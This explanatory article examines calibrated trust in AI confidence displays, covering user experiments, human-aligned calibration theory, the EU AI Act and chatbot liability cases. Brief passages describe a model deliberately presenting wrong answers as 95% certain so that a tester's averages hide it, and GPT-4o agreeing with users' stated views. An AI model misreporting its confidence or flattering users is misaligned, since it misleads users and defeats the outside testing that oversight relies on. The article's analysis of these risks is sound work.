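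In the second experiment, participants read before practising whether their system was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated. After each practice task they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw how accurate the system had been. This time 74% recognised the overconfident system and 76% the underconfident one.

| System | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
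|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, no help | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident, no help | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| Underconfident, no help | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated, with help | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident, with help | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |
| Underconfident, with help | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |

(The rates are useful for comparing groups but can't be shares of all the advice. Someone who rejected 73% of all the right advice would get at most 49% of the photographs right, and people averaged 65% without any AI.)

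Among people with the overconfident system, the help reduced overreliance by almost 10 points but increased underreliance by 7. Their gain in accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 4.0. The help may therefore have done some good, but it probably did not recover all 4.7 points people lost by having an overconfident system instead of a calibrated one. This comparison is also between two separate experiments, whose participants may have differed in other ways.

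People who learned that the confidence was wrong also lost trust in the answers, although the answers were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, and take too much confidence for arrogance and too little for a lack of skill. The wording of the help may also have reduced trust. Its example of overconfidence was a system that showed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the real system's average confidence of 80% would have estimated its accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people managed alone. But the example of underconfidence exaggerated the gap too, which should have made people follow the underconfident system more, yet their underreliance hardly changed.

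### Learning from results

Ten practice tasks may be too few. A system that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time, so seven right answers out of ten are weak evidence that a system claiming 80% is overconfident. A gap of 10 percentage points exceeds the usual margin of error only after roughly 60 to 80 answers with known outcomes.

People did much better with more feedback in an experiment in Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026). The 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. They did this 50 times. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence meant. The system was right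 half the time. Its confidence was reasonable, too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right.

| The system's confidence | Judgements correct, first 10 trials | Judgements correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people using the overconfident system did as well as those using the standard one. They accepted 62% of its wrong verdicts at first but 19% in the last ten trials, when they also accepted 92% of its correct verdicts.

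Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

log-odds of the accuracy a person expects = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the stated confidence.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%. The number *b* is a person's general trust in the system, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. At the start, people expected a system that stated 50% to be right about 65% of the time. By the end, according to the fitted values, those with the overconfident system treated a stated 66% as a 50% chance of being right. The system was actually right half the time when it stated about 73%, so they had made most of the correction needed.

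Reversed confidence was much harder. In that group, 44% of people were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People apparently start out believing that higher confidence means a better answer, and many never gave up that belief.

This experiment made learning unusually easy. The system's confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have used it to tell whether a verdict was right in 97% of cases. Its discrimination score would be above 0.99, far higher than is typical on realistic factual questions. The overconfidence was also nearly twice as large as in the city experiment, which made it easier to notice. Participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the system's, and they received immediate feedback on every verdict, which chatbot users rarely get. The two experiments are therefore compatible.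 People can learn to correct a consistent bias if they see enough results, but a short warning and ten examples may only make them trust the system less.

### Why a calibrated model may not be enough

Developers could calibrate a model's confidence for users who struggle to correct it themselves. But users often have their own opinions, and calibrated confidence can mislead people who combine the two. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves this for decisions with two options.

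The theorem concerns a person who forms a view, sees the model's confidence that the answer is yes, and then decides between yes and no. It assumes that the person follows a monotone rule, meaning that if they say yes at some combination of their own confidence and the model's, they also say yes when either or both are higher. This seems sensible, since more confidence in yes should never be a reason to switch to no. The theorem states that there are infinitely many situations in which every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is higher when yes is more likely.

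Four equally common cases are enough to show how this can happen. The table gives the true chance that the answer is yes.

| | Model's confidence in yes: 0.4 | Model's confidence in yes: 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| User leans no | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| User leans yes | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The model is calibrated. When it gives yes a probability of 0.4, the answer is yes in (0.10 + 0.70)/2 = 40% of cases, and when it gives 0.6, the answer is yes in (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 60%. The user's leanings are informative too, because the answer is yes in 57.5% of cases where they lean yes and 42.5% where they lean no.

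The best rule is to choose the more likely answer in each cell. The user says no in the top left cell and is right 90% of the time, says yes in the top right (75%) and bottom left (70%), and says no in the bottom right (55%), for an average of 72.5%. But this rule requires a user who leans yes to say yes when the model's confidence is 0.4 and no when it is 0.6. A user who never lowers their trust as the model's confidence rises does best by also saying yes in the bottom right cell, where they are right only 45% of the time. Their average is then 70%, which is still better than relying on the model alone (60%) or on their own leaning alone (57.5%).

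A pattern like this could arise when the same thing misleads both the user and the model. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection when a patient looks flushed, and a model flags one when the pulse is fast. A patient who has just run for a bus shows both signs. Agreement between the doctor and the model could then be weaker evidence of infection than either sign alone.

The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not that they are common or that the loss, 2.5 points in this example, is large. People may also be able to learn a rule that isn't monotone. A user who leans yes here faces a similar problem to the participants with reversed confidence, more than half of whom learned to read the number in reverse. Their task was easier, though, because the reversal applied to every trial, while here it applies only when the user leans yes.

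### Human-aligned confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement, that a model's confidence be human-aligned. This means that yes never becomes less likely when the user's confidence and the model's confidence both rise or stay the same. If the model's confidence is perfectly aligned, some monotone rule is always as good as the best possible rule. The example breaks the requirement twice. When the user leans yes, the chance of yes falls from 0.70 to 0.45 as the model's confidence rises. When the model's confidence is 0.6, the chance of yes falls from 0.75 to 0.45 as the user's leaning changes from no to yes.

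Developers can get aligned confidence by calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's confidence. They sort past cases by how sure the user was, then split each group by the model's original confidence. In each subgroup they calculate the share of cases where the answer was yes, and the model shows that share in future cases of the same kind. In the example, it would show 10% or 75% to a user who leans no, and 70% or 45% to a user who leans yes. Users who say yes when the number is above 50%, and no otherwise, would then be right in 72.5% of cases.

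The new number already accounts for the user's opinion, so users shouldn't count it again. A user who leans yes and sees 45% may think their own view is enough to justify answering yes, which would bring their accuracy back to 70%. They would be right to depart from the number only if they knew something that their stated confidence didn't reflect. The display could also look perverse, because two people asking the same model the same question would see 75% and 45%, and the one who leans yes would see the lower figure.

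Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in 15,063 judgements that 471 Americans made in an earlier study. The tasks were to date paintings, detect sarcasm, recognise cities and guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People raised or lowered their confidence in line with the model's, whatever they had thought before, so on average they behaved as the theory assumes. The model's confidence was almost perfectly aligned on the city task, which was also the only one where people with the model discriminated better than the model alone.

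Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the other tasks don't fit this one well. Alignment was worst on the census task, where the largest violation was 0.298, about the same as in the example above. Yet people using the model had a discrimination score of 0.799 there, nearly equal to the model's own 0.800. On the paintings task, the largest violation was only 0.058, but people using the model scored 0.820 and the model alone scored 0.867. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for an experiment that varies alignment within one task.

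### The card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report an experiment they ran with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw an AI system's estimate of the chance that it was red and could revise their guess. Each right guess earned a point worth 12 pence, and each wrong one lost a point.

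The system was calibrated by design. Each estimate appeared with two piles, one with more red cards than the estimate and one with fewer, and the two averaged out to the estimate. To change the alignment, the researchers changed which cards people saw. The first group saw an ordinary random sample. The second group's sample exaggerated the difference between the pile and the estimate. The third group's sample was biased towards the estimate, so if the pile had more red than the estimate, people tended to see too much black. The fourth group saw cards biased in the same way as the third, but the researchers had recalibrated the system's estimates for each of four levels of user confidence. They used data from 302 of the 703 participants to do this, which left about 100 for each group.

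| Cards people saw | Largest violation of alignment |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the system's estimate | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the system's estimate | 0.20 |
| Biased towards the original estimate, with recalibrated estimates | 0.12 |

When people's first guess was the worse bet, those in the first two groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third. Shared mistakes probably contributed a lot to this difference. In the third group, the visible cards were biased towards the system's estimate, so the system disagreed with people's first guesses less often and had fewer chances to correct them.

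The groups also saw different cards, so the 15 points are not a good estimate of what developers could gain by aligning a model. Comparing the third and fourth groups is fairer because only the system's estimates differed. In that comparison, recalibration led to a rise of about 2 points in the share of final guesses that were the better bet, whether or not the first guess had been. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been the better bet and weak when it had not.

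The theorem doesn't explain the larger difference either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well people in this game could have done with the best monotone rule, and found that misalignment barely lowered that limit. But people in the misaligned group fell further short of it, perhaps because they found it harder to discover the right way to combine the two sources.

### Learning to combine two opinions

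*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies that difficulty mathematically. It measures a learner's regret, which is how much the learner loses in total over a series of decisions compared with someone who used the best rule from the start.

Suppose a user has 4 levels of confidence and the model has 12. Without alignment, the user may have to learn about each of the 48 combinations separately. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only 4 cutoffs, one for each level of their own confidence, such as "when I'm fairly doubtful, say yes if the model is above 70%". The number of cutoffs stays at 4 however finely the model divides its confidence.

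With *H* levels of user confidence, *B* levels of model confidence and *T* decisions, and leaving out constant factors, the results are:

- without alignment, every method of learning has a regret of at least √(*H* × *B* × *T*) in some situations;
- with perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to at most √(*H* × *T* × log *T*).

The second expression no longer depends on *B*, the number of model confidence levels. Regret per decision shrinks with experience in both cases, but without alignment the number of decisions needed to reach a given average loss can grow in proportion to *H* × *B*. When *H* is small enough relative to *T*, a tighter analysis removes *H* from the second expression as well.

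These results are for an algorithm that remembers every past case, which Corvelo Benz and colleagues present as a way to study how hard the problem is, not as a replacement for the person deciding. They tested it on data from two earlier experiments, including the card game. A learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even when the alignment was imperfect, as long as a weaker form of it held. The participants with reversed confidence showed that human users start with a similar assumption, so aligned confidence would suit the way they already learn.

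### What the model needs to know about the user

A model has to find out how sure the user is before it can adjust its confidence to the user's. It could ask before showing its answer, but in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who answered first had higher odds of accepting a wrong prediction. It can't wait until afterwards, because its own confidence changes the user's. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. If that effect carries over to later questions, the user's "80%" may mean something different after a month of use, and the developers would have to recalibrate the model.

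Users often state an opinion in their prompt, but a model may just agree with it, as GPT-4o tended to do in Koyuturk and colleagues' survival tasks. Calibrating the model's estimates within each level of user confidence instead moves them towards the user's view only as far as past results justify, and may move them away from it.

This adjustment requires many past cases with known outcomes. The card game had 20 subgroups (four levels of user confidence with five divisions each), and after exclusions the 302 people supplied about 6,200 rounds, or about 300 per subgroup. The researchers also knew the exact share of red cards in every pile. A hospital would know only whether each patient had the disease, which is a noisier guide to the chance of disease in similar patients. The cases can come from other people, as they did in the game, but then a user who is much better or worse than average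 at judging their own knowledge will get the wrong adjustment. The theory also covers only decisions with two options, and a chatbot that answers open questions has no obvious set of levels to sort its users into.

### What the user needs to know about the model

Users need to find out when the model was right. The 2026 results assume that users learn the outcome of every decision, whatever they chose. This is realistic for a trader who can watch the price of a share they didn't buy, or a doctor who starts an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive, but not for a doctor who withholds a treatment and never sees whether it would have worked. People who ask a chatbot about history or tax may get no feedback unless they check. If they learn the outcome of one answer in ten, the 60 to 80 results needed to notice a 10-point bias would take 600 to 800 answers, and the developer might replace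 the model before then.

Users' learned adjustments to a model's confidence also remain useful only while that confidence keeps the same meaning. An update that fixed a model's overconfidence would at first hurt users who had learned to discount it, because they would trust the model too little. Developers might be tempted to misstate confidence on purpose. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated confidence than with calibrated confidence. If users are too attached to their own answers, a model that exaggerates its confidence could push them towards better ones. But people in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to discount exaggerated confidence within 50 trials, so the benefit might not last if users get good feedback. Li and colleagues also warn that anyone able to adjust confidence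 to influence users could do so against the users' interests.

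## Arguments, law and company policy on who is responsible

Developers need information about users to make a model's confidence useful, and users need information about the model to interpret that confidence. This doesn't settle who has to act, or who should bear the loss when someone accepts a wrong answer. A hospital may be best placed to stop a doctor from accepting a wrong diagnosis, but a court may still make the software company pay for the resulting harm.

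*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) groups remedies for overreliance by whether they change the model, the system around it or the user. Developers can train the model to express uncertainty and to agree less readily with users. Designers can, for example, add an extra click or a statement of the model's limits to the system. Teachers and employers can educate the user. Most people think more than one of these matters, but they disagree about which should carry most of the burden.

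### The case for the developer

*AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that chatbots increasingly cause real harm and that US courts should hold the companies behind them responsible. One reason to start with the developer is that it has evidence about how likely each answer is to be right. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than readers could. Only the developer can decide whether users see that confidence.

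A change to a model also reaches everyone who uses it. Teaching a million people for two hours each takes two million hours, and many will forget the lesson. When OpenAI made a newer model guess less often than an earlier one, no user had to learn anything.

Critics also worry that teaching users can become an excuse for a bad product. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that education may bring diminishing returns when a system's design encourages overreliance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people often can't do the oversight that government policies assign to them, and that these policies let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for flawed algorithms. A chatbot company that has told its users to check everything could likewise blame them for every error they accept. It would then have little reason to stop its models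 from guessing, especially if users are happier with a wrong answer than with none.

The best argument against holding the developer responsible is that it doesn't know what an answer is for. Suppose a company had to pay for wrong answers but lost nothing by declining. It might require its model to be 90% sure before answering. A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would want an answer whenever the model was more than 50% sure, so the 90% threshold would deny them many useful answers. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that strict liability could also drive chatbots out of some countries, and quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that many uses of AI agents might not be commercially viable.

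The developer's ignorance of the stakes hardly justifies leaving the user all the checking, because the developer can ask the user to tell the model how serious a mistake would be, as Kalai and colleagues propose. And if a service can't pay for the harm it does, its withdrawal may be no loss. Too much caution is a more serious risk where a service does a lot of good that its developer can't charge for, because the developer would bear the full cost of its errors and receive only part of the benefit.

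### The case for the user

Users know what they will do with an answer, and they can consult evidence that the model never had. They may also be able to carry good habits from one model to the next. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes trust calibration and critical thinking as general skills that people already use to deal with distortion by other people, and that also help them judge newspaper columns and corporate announcements about AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a growing body of work that promotes AI literacy among the public, based on the idea that literate users can get more of AI's benefits with fewer of its risks.

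The habit of checking independent sources also gives users some protection against developers. Users who have it don't need to assume that the company behind the model is competent or honest. If the company leaves out a confidence display, or adjusts one to keep people using its product, they still have a way to catch mistakes.

However, there is little evidence that such skills carry over between models. What pupils learned in the workshop that Clerc and colleagues tested seems to have carried over from one school subject to another, but nobody tested the pupils on a very different system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites a study in which digital literacy increased trust in medical AI while AI literacy reduced it, so even closely related kinds of knowledge can have opposite effects on trust.

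The same paper describes an inverted U in which novices tend to reject AI wholesale, people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. If that is right, people won't learn to judge AI just by using it more. They would need practice in telling when a system is likely to succeed and when it is likely to fail, and some of that knowledge goes out of date whenever the developer updates the model.

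Fairness is also a problem, because the people who most need correction are often the least able to provide it themselves. In Koyuturk and colleagues' survival tasks, people who started with worse rankings also got worse advice from GPT-4o. A policy that relies on users' judgement would leave most errors with people who have little time or knowledge, unless someone else helps them.

### Dividing the work

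A third position is that each party should do what it alone can do, or can do much more easily than the others. Ibrahim and colleagues take roughly this view, arguing that regulation and education can achieve only so much without better measurement and design. This position also gives some responsibility to the organisations that use AI systems, such as hospitals, banks and employers, which EU law calls deployers.

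| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chance that an answer is wrong | Developer, through the model | Users can't see the model's internal confidence |
| Test whether those estimates are reliable | Developer or an outside tester | One user sees too few outcomes |
| Decide how much an error would matter | User or deployer | The model doesn't know how they will use the answer |
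| Leave enough time for checking | Deployer | It controls workload and deadlines |
| Consult evidence from outside the model | User or deployer | They may have a patient, a contract or a colleague to consult |

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that when an outcome depends partly on a model's contribution, it can become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Users may also treat a system as a collaborator and defer to its judgement. If the burden is shared, each party may therefore assume that another has done the checking.

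Suppose a developer and a user would each catch 80% of errors if they thought nobody else was checking. If both keep up that effort and their mistakes are independent, 4% of errors get through. If each relies on the other and catches only 40%, 36% get through, which is more than the 20% that either would have missed alone. Sharing responsibility therefore works better when each party has a definite task than when everyone has a general duty to be careful.

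### When a model reports on its own reliability

The main objection to relying on the model is that its stated confidence is one more output that users have to trust. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, tried to confirm a court decision ChatGPT had cited by asking ChatGPT whether the decision was real. It replied that the decision was real and that the other cases it had cited were in the main legal databases. The result, which Ibrahim and colleagues mention, was a court brief that cited six cases that did not exist.

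A model that is mistaken about itself can misstate its confidence without intending to deceive. A user can't verify a single "95% sure", but an outside tester with 1,000 such answers and an answer key can estimate the share that are right to within about 1.4 percentage points. Users can then rely on the test results instead of the model's stated confidence. This has an advantage over asking them to judge each answer, since one organisation can do the testing for everybody.

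The test results apply only to questions like the ones in the test. The model that Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. A developer could publish an excellent result for trivia and mathematics even if the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers about tenancy law were right. Testers also cannot score advice that has no agreed right answer.

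Deception is harder to deal with. Training with the squared-error penalty makes an honest probability the best report wherever someone scores the answers, but it doesn't guarantee honest reports where nobody does, particularly if other training has rewarded the model for keeping users satisfied. Overall averages can also hide occasional misreporting. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 1,000 answers and would normally get 50 wrong. If it deliberately presents wrong answers as 95% certain in ten of those cases, a tester would find about 60 errors. Chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in twelve, so the tester would have no strong reason to suspect anything, even if those ten answers were the ones that mattered most.

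Developers can also assess a model without asking it about itself, by reading its confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible answers, using a second model to check the first, or comparing its statements with the pages it cites, as Agnoli and colleagues did with a classifier. These methods make it harder for a model to mislead users by describing itself falsely. Honest mistakes can still get through, since two models trained on much the same text may share a popular misconception.

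So the objection is a good reason to test confidence displays and to keep some evidence outside the model's control, but not to do without the displays. Users without one must still decide whether to trust the answer, usually with less information.

### When errors are rare or too hard to check

The main objection to relying on the user is that users become less vigilant as a system improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the accuracy-trust paradox. It argues that accuracy creates trust and that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice its failures, so more capable systems are harder to supervise.

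*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Each good result encourages more reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one answer out of 500, and someone asks it ten questions a day. They will get a serious mistake about every 50 days, but if they check one answer in ten at random, they will catch one only about every 500 days. They may therefore go more than a year with almost no sign that checking is worthwhile.

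Checking a model's answers less over time is often reasonable. If one answer in 500 is wrong, a two-minute check that catches every error is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose the user more than 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. Someone who stops checking restaurant recommendations has adjusted sensibly. Checking less is dangerous where errors are rare but very harmful, as in medicine or aviation, and where people keep the habits they formed on easier questions.

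Users also can't check some answers. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as AI improves, because wrong answers look more convincing. They conclude that measuring overreliance will become more important as models improve, even if cases become less common.

Users can sometimes check an answer without understanding it. They can run a program to see whether it works, ask a specialist, or demand a result in a form that is easier to check than to produce, such as a maze with the path highlighted. But nobody can test a forecast of next year's house prices in advance, and a specialist who uses the same model may not be an independent check. In those cases users need some estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong, so the objection to relying on users comes back to how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

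### What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The European Union's AI Act divides these duties. It uses the term "provider" for the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which weakened one of these duties and postponed two others.

| | Who has the duty | Whom it is meant to help | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
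| Article 4: AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Their staff and others who operate AI for them | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 13: information | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14: human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | People who oversee the system for a deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

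Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The new text, quoted in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guide *AI literacy*, adds that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to the burden on companies, particularly small ones, and to evidence from stakeholders that a strict duty would not suit every organisation.

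The duty still covers chatbots and organisations of any size. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, so employers have a reason to keep records of their training. Those records would show that an employer had taught its staff, but not that the teaching worked. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors followed planted errors even after 20 hours of training.

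Articles 13 and 14 cover only high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment, for asylum decisions or as safety components of certain products. The later date applies to systems in regulated products, and the earlier one to other high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to tell deployers what level of accuracy to expect, which circumstances could affect it and, where applicable, how to interpret the system's output. It does not expressly require a confidence estimate for each answer.

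The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to deliver a system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, it goes beyond awareness and requires two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

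Article 14 of the AI Act places the duty to make people aware of automation bias on providers alone. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this doesn't match the causes of the bias. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training and how accountable workers are for their decisions, all of which can affect whether people follow a machine uncritically. They think it plausible to read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support.

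Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat a notice about automation bias as enough to make people aware of it. A sentence in the manual would then satisfy the law, although general warnings have had weak effects in most experiments. They argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely.

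Even that reading would be difficult to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because a person might have made the same mistake without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine working conditions, including time stamps that might show whether anyone had looked at the cases properly. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. If a recruitment system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a provider's statistical test may flag unfairness, but the employer may still judge the process fair.

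The law could also lead people to trust AI too little. Article 14 mentions overreliance but not underreliance, so providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to override them. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that deployers would bear the consequences of the resulting errors, and that the rights of the people affected could suffer. A hospital whose staff rejected good advice as often as bad would satisfy the wording about automation bias without achieving calibrated trust.

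Most people who use a chatbot at home fall outside this arrangement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that people using AI for purely personal activities are not deployers and have no deployer's duties. But they also have no right to be taught under Article 4 or to receive instructions under Article 13. How courts treat wrong answers matters more for them.

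### What courts have decided

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case with the six invented citations, a federal judge in New York fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The ruling is the clearest example of responsibility falling on the user, and it applies a professional duty that existed long before chatbots. Lawyers can look up a case in minutes, and courts and opponents rely on them to do it.

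In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and the chatbot said that passengers could apply after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and that the answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Other courts need not follow the decision.

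Disclaimers helped the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon established that this was false and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had access to the real court document. The court also found no proof of negligence and no damages that Walters could recover. Because the ruling rested on several grounds, it doesn't establish that a warning protects a company when a reader believes a false answer.

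In May 2026, a Munich court placed much more of the burden on the developer. Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. In LG München I (2026), the court held Google directly liable because the summaries were Google's own content and not mere search results. Google therefore couldn't use the legal protections for search engines and for companies that host other people's material. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that the court granted an interim injunction, which barred Google from repeating the claims but did not award damages. Google has announced an appeal.

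Techdirt reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results. The linked pages drew no connection between the publishers and the scams, so even a reader who opened them all would have found only that the connection was unsupported, and people rarely open such links. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google's later response still said people can "dig deeper and verify".

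The court also considered who could have checked the summaries more easily. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* quotes its finding that Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone else. The publishers had complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026 and then through Google's online form. According to the translated judgment from PPC Land (2026), Google replied on 24 February asking for more information. The court's reasoning resembles the argument that responsibility should go to the party with the evidence, but it applies most easily to claims that a system can check against a text.

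| Case | Who received the false answer | Who bore the loss or had to act | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Lawyer | Lawyer | Professional duty to verify filings |
| *Moffatt* | Customer | Business using the chatbot | Negligent information on its own website |
| *Walters* | Journalist | Claimant, whose case failed | Warnings, no negligence, no recoverable damages |
| Munich | People searching the web | Developer | The summary was its own statement |

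The Georgia and Munich decisions concern the reputation of someone who never used the AI system. Teaching users would protect such people only indirectly, since a publisher can't make every stranger check what Google says about it. The cases also involved different laws and remedies, so they don't simply contradict each other. According to SKW Schwarz, a law firm that compared the Munich decision with another German ruling, the two German rulings share the view that if people understand an AI output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as though it had written it.

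American courts may yet go further than the Georgia decision. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google must now defend the case, but the court has not found it liable.

### What companies ask of models and of users

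AI companies publish two kinds of rules that bear on calibrated trust. Documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave, while consumer terms set out what users agree to. The table compares the constitution of January 2026 and the Model Spec of December 2025 with Anthropic's consumer terms from 2025 and OpenAI's from December 2024.

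| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should do when unsure | Be calibrated and open about its confidence | Express doubt when it would or should change what the user does |
| What the model should do about dependence | Avoid encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection | Support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging emotional reliance |
| What users should do | Confirm outputs independently before relying on them | Evaluate outputs for accuracy before using or sharing them, and not treat them as the only source of truth |

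Anthropic comes close to defining calibrated trust in its constitution. It accepts that people can reasonably depend on a source they can't verify, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and their trust responds to that reliability. Anthropic wants Claude to help bring about the same relationship between people and AI. OpenAI gives more practical guidance on when to hedge, and asks its models to express uncertainty more readily when an error could do serious harm.

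The rules for models are written on the assumption that people will rely on some answers without checking, though under the terms they are supposed to check them all. OpenAI's rule on hedging, for example, makes sense only if users don't already check everything, since otherwise a hedge could not change what they do. Someone who followed Anthropic's terms and independently confirmed every output would not need calibrated trust, because they would behave the same way however reliable the model was. They would also lose much of the time the model was supposed to save.

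Companies have a legal reason to tell users to check every answer. A broad instruction protects them if a user sues, and a lawyer drafting it has no reason to exempt the answers that are probably safe. But few people read such terms, and hardly anyone follows them. The Munich case also shows the limits of such terms, because the publishers had never agreed to rely on Google's users to check its summaries.

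The rules for models aren't guarantees either. A company can ask for calibration and still release a model that often guesses, as Artificial Analysis found with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so users can't infer a model's behaviour from the company's rules for it. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates include wrong answers that the model worded doubtfully, so they don't measure exactly how far each model departs from its rules.

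Companies could make the two sets of rules more compatible by publishing how often a model's answers are right at each level of stated confidence, for the kinds of questions people actually ask. The terms could then tell users which answers need checking and for what purposes. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly call for simple summaries of expected performance, because an ordinary user can't do much with a benchmark score of 85%.
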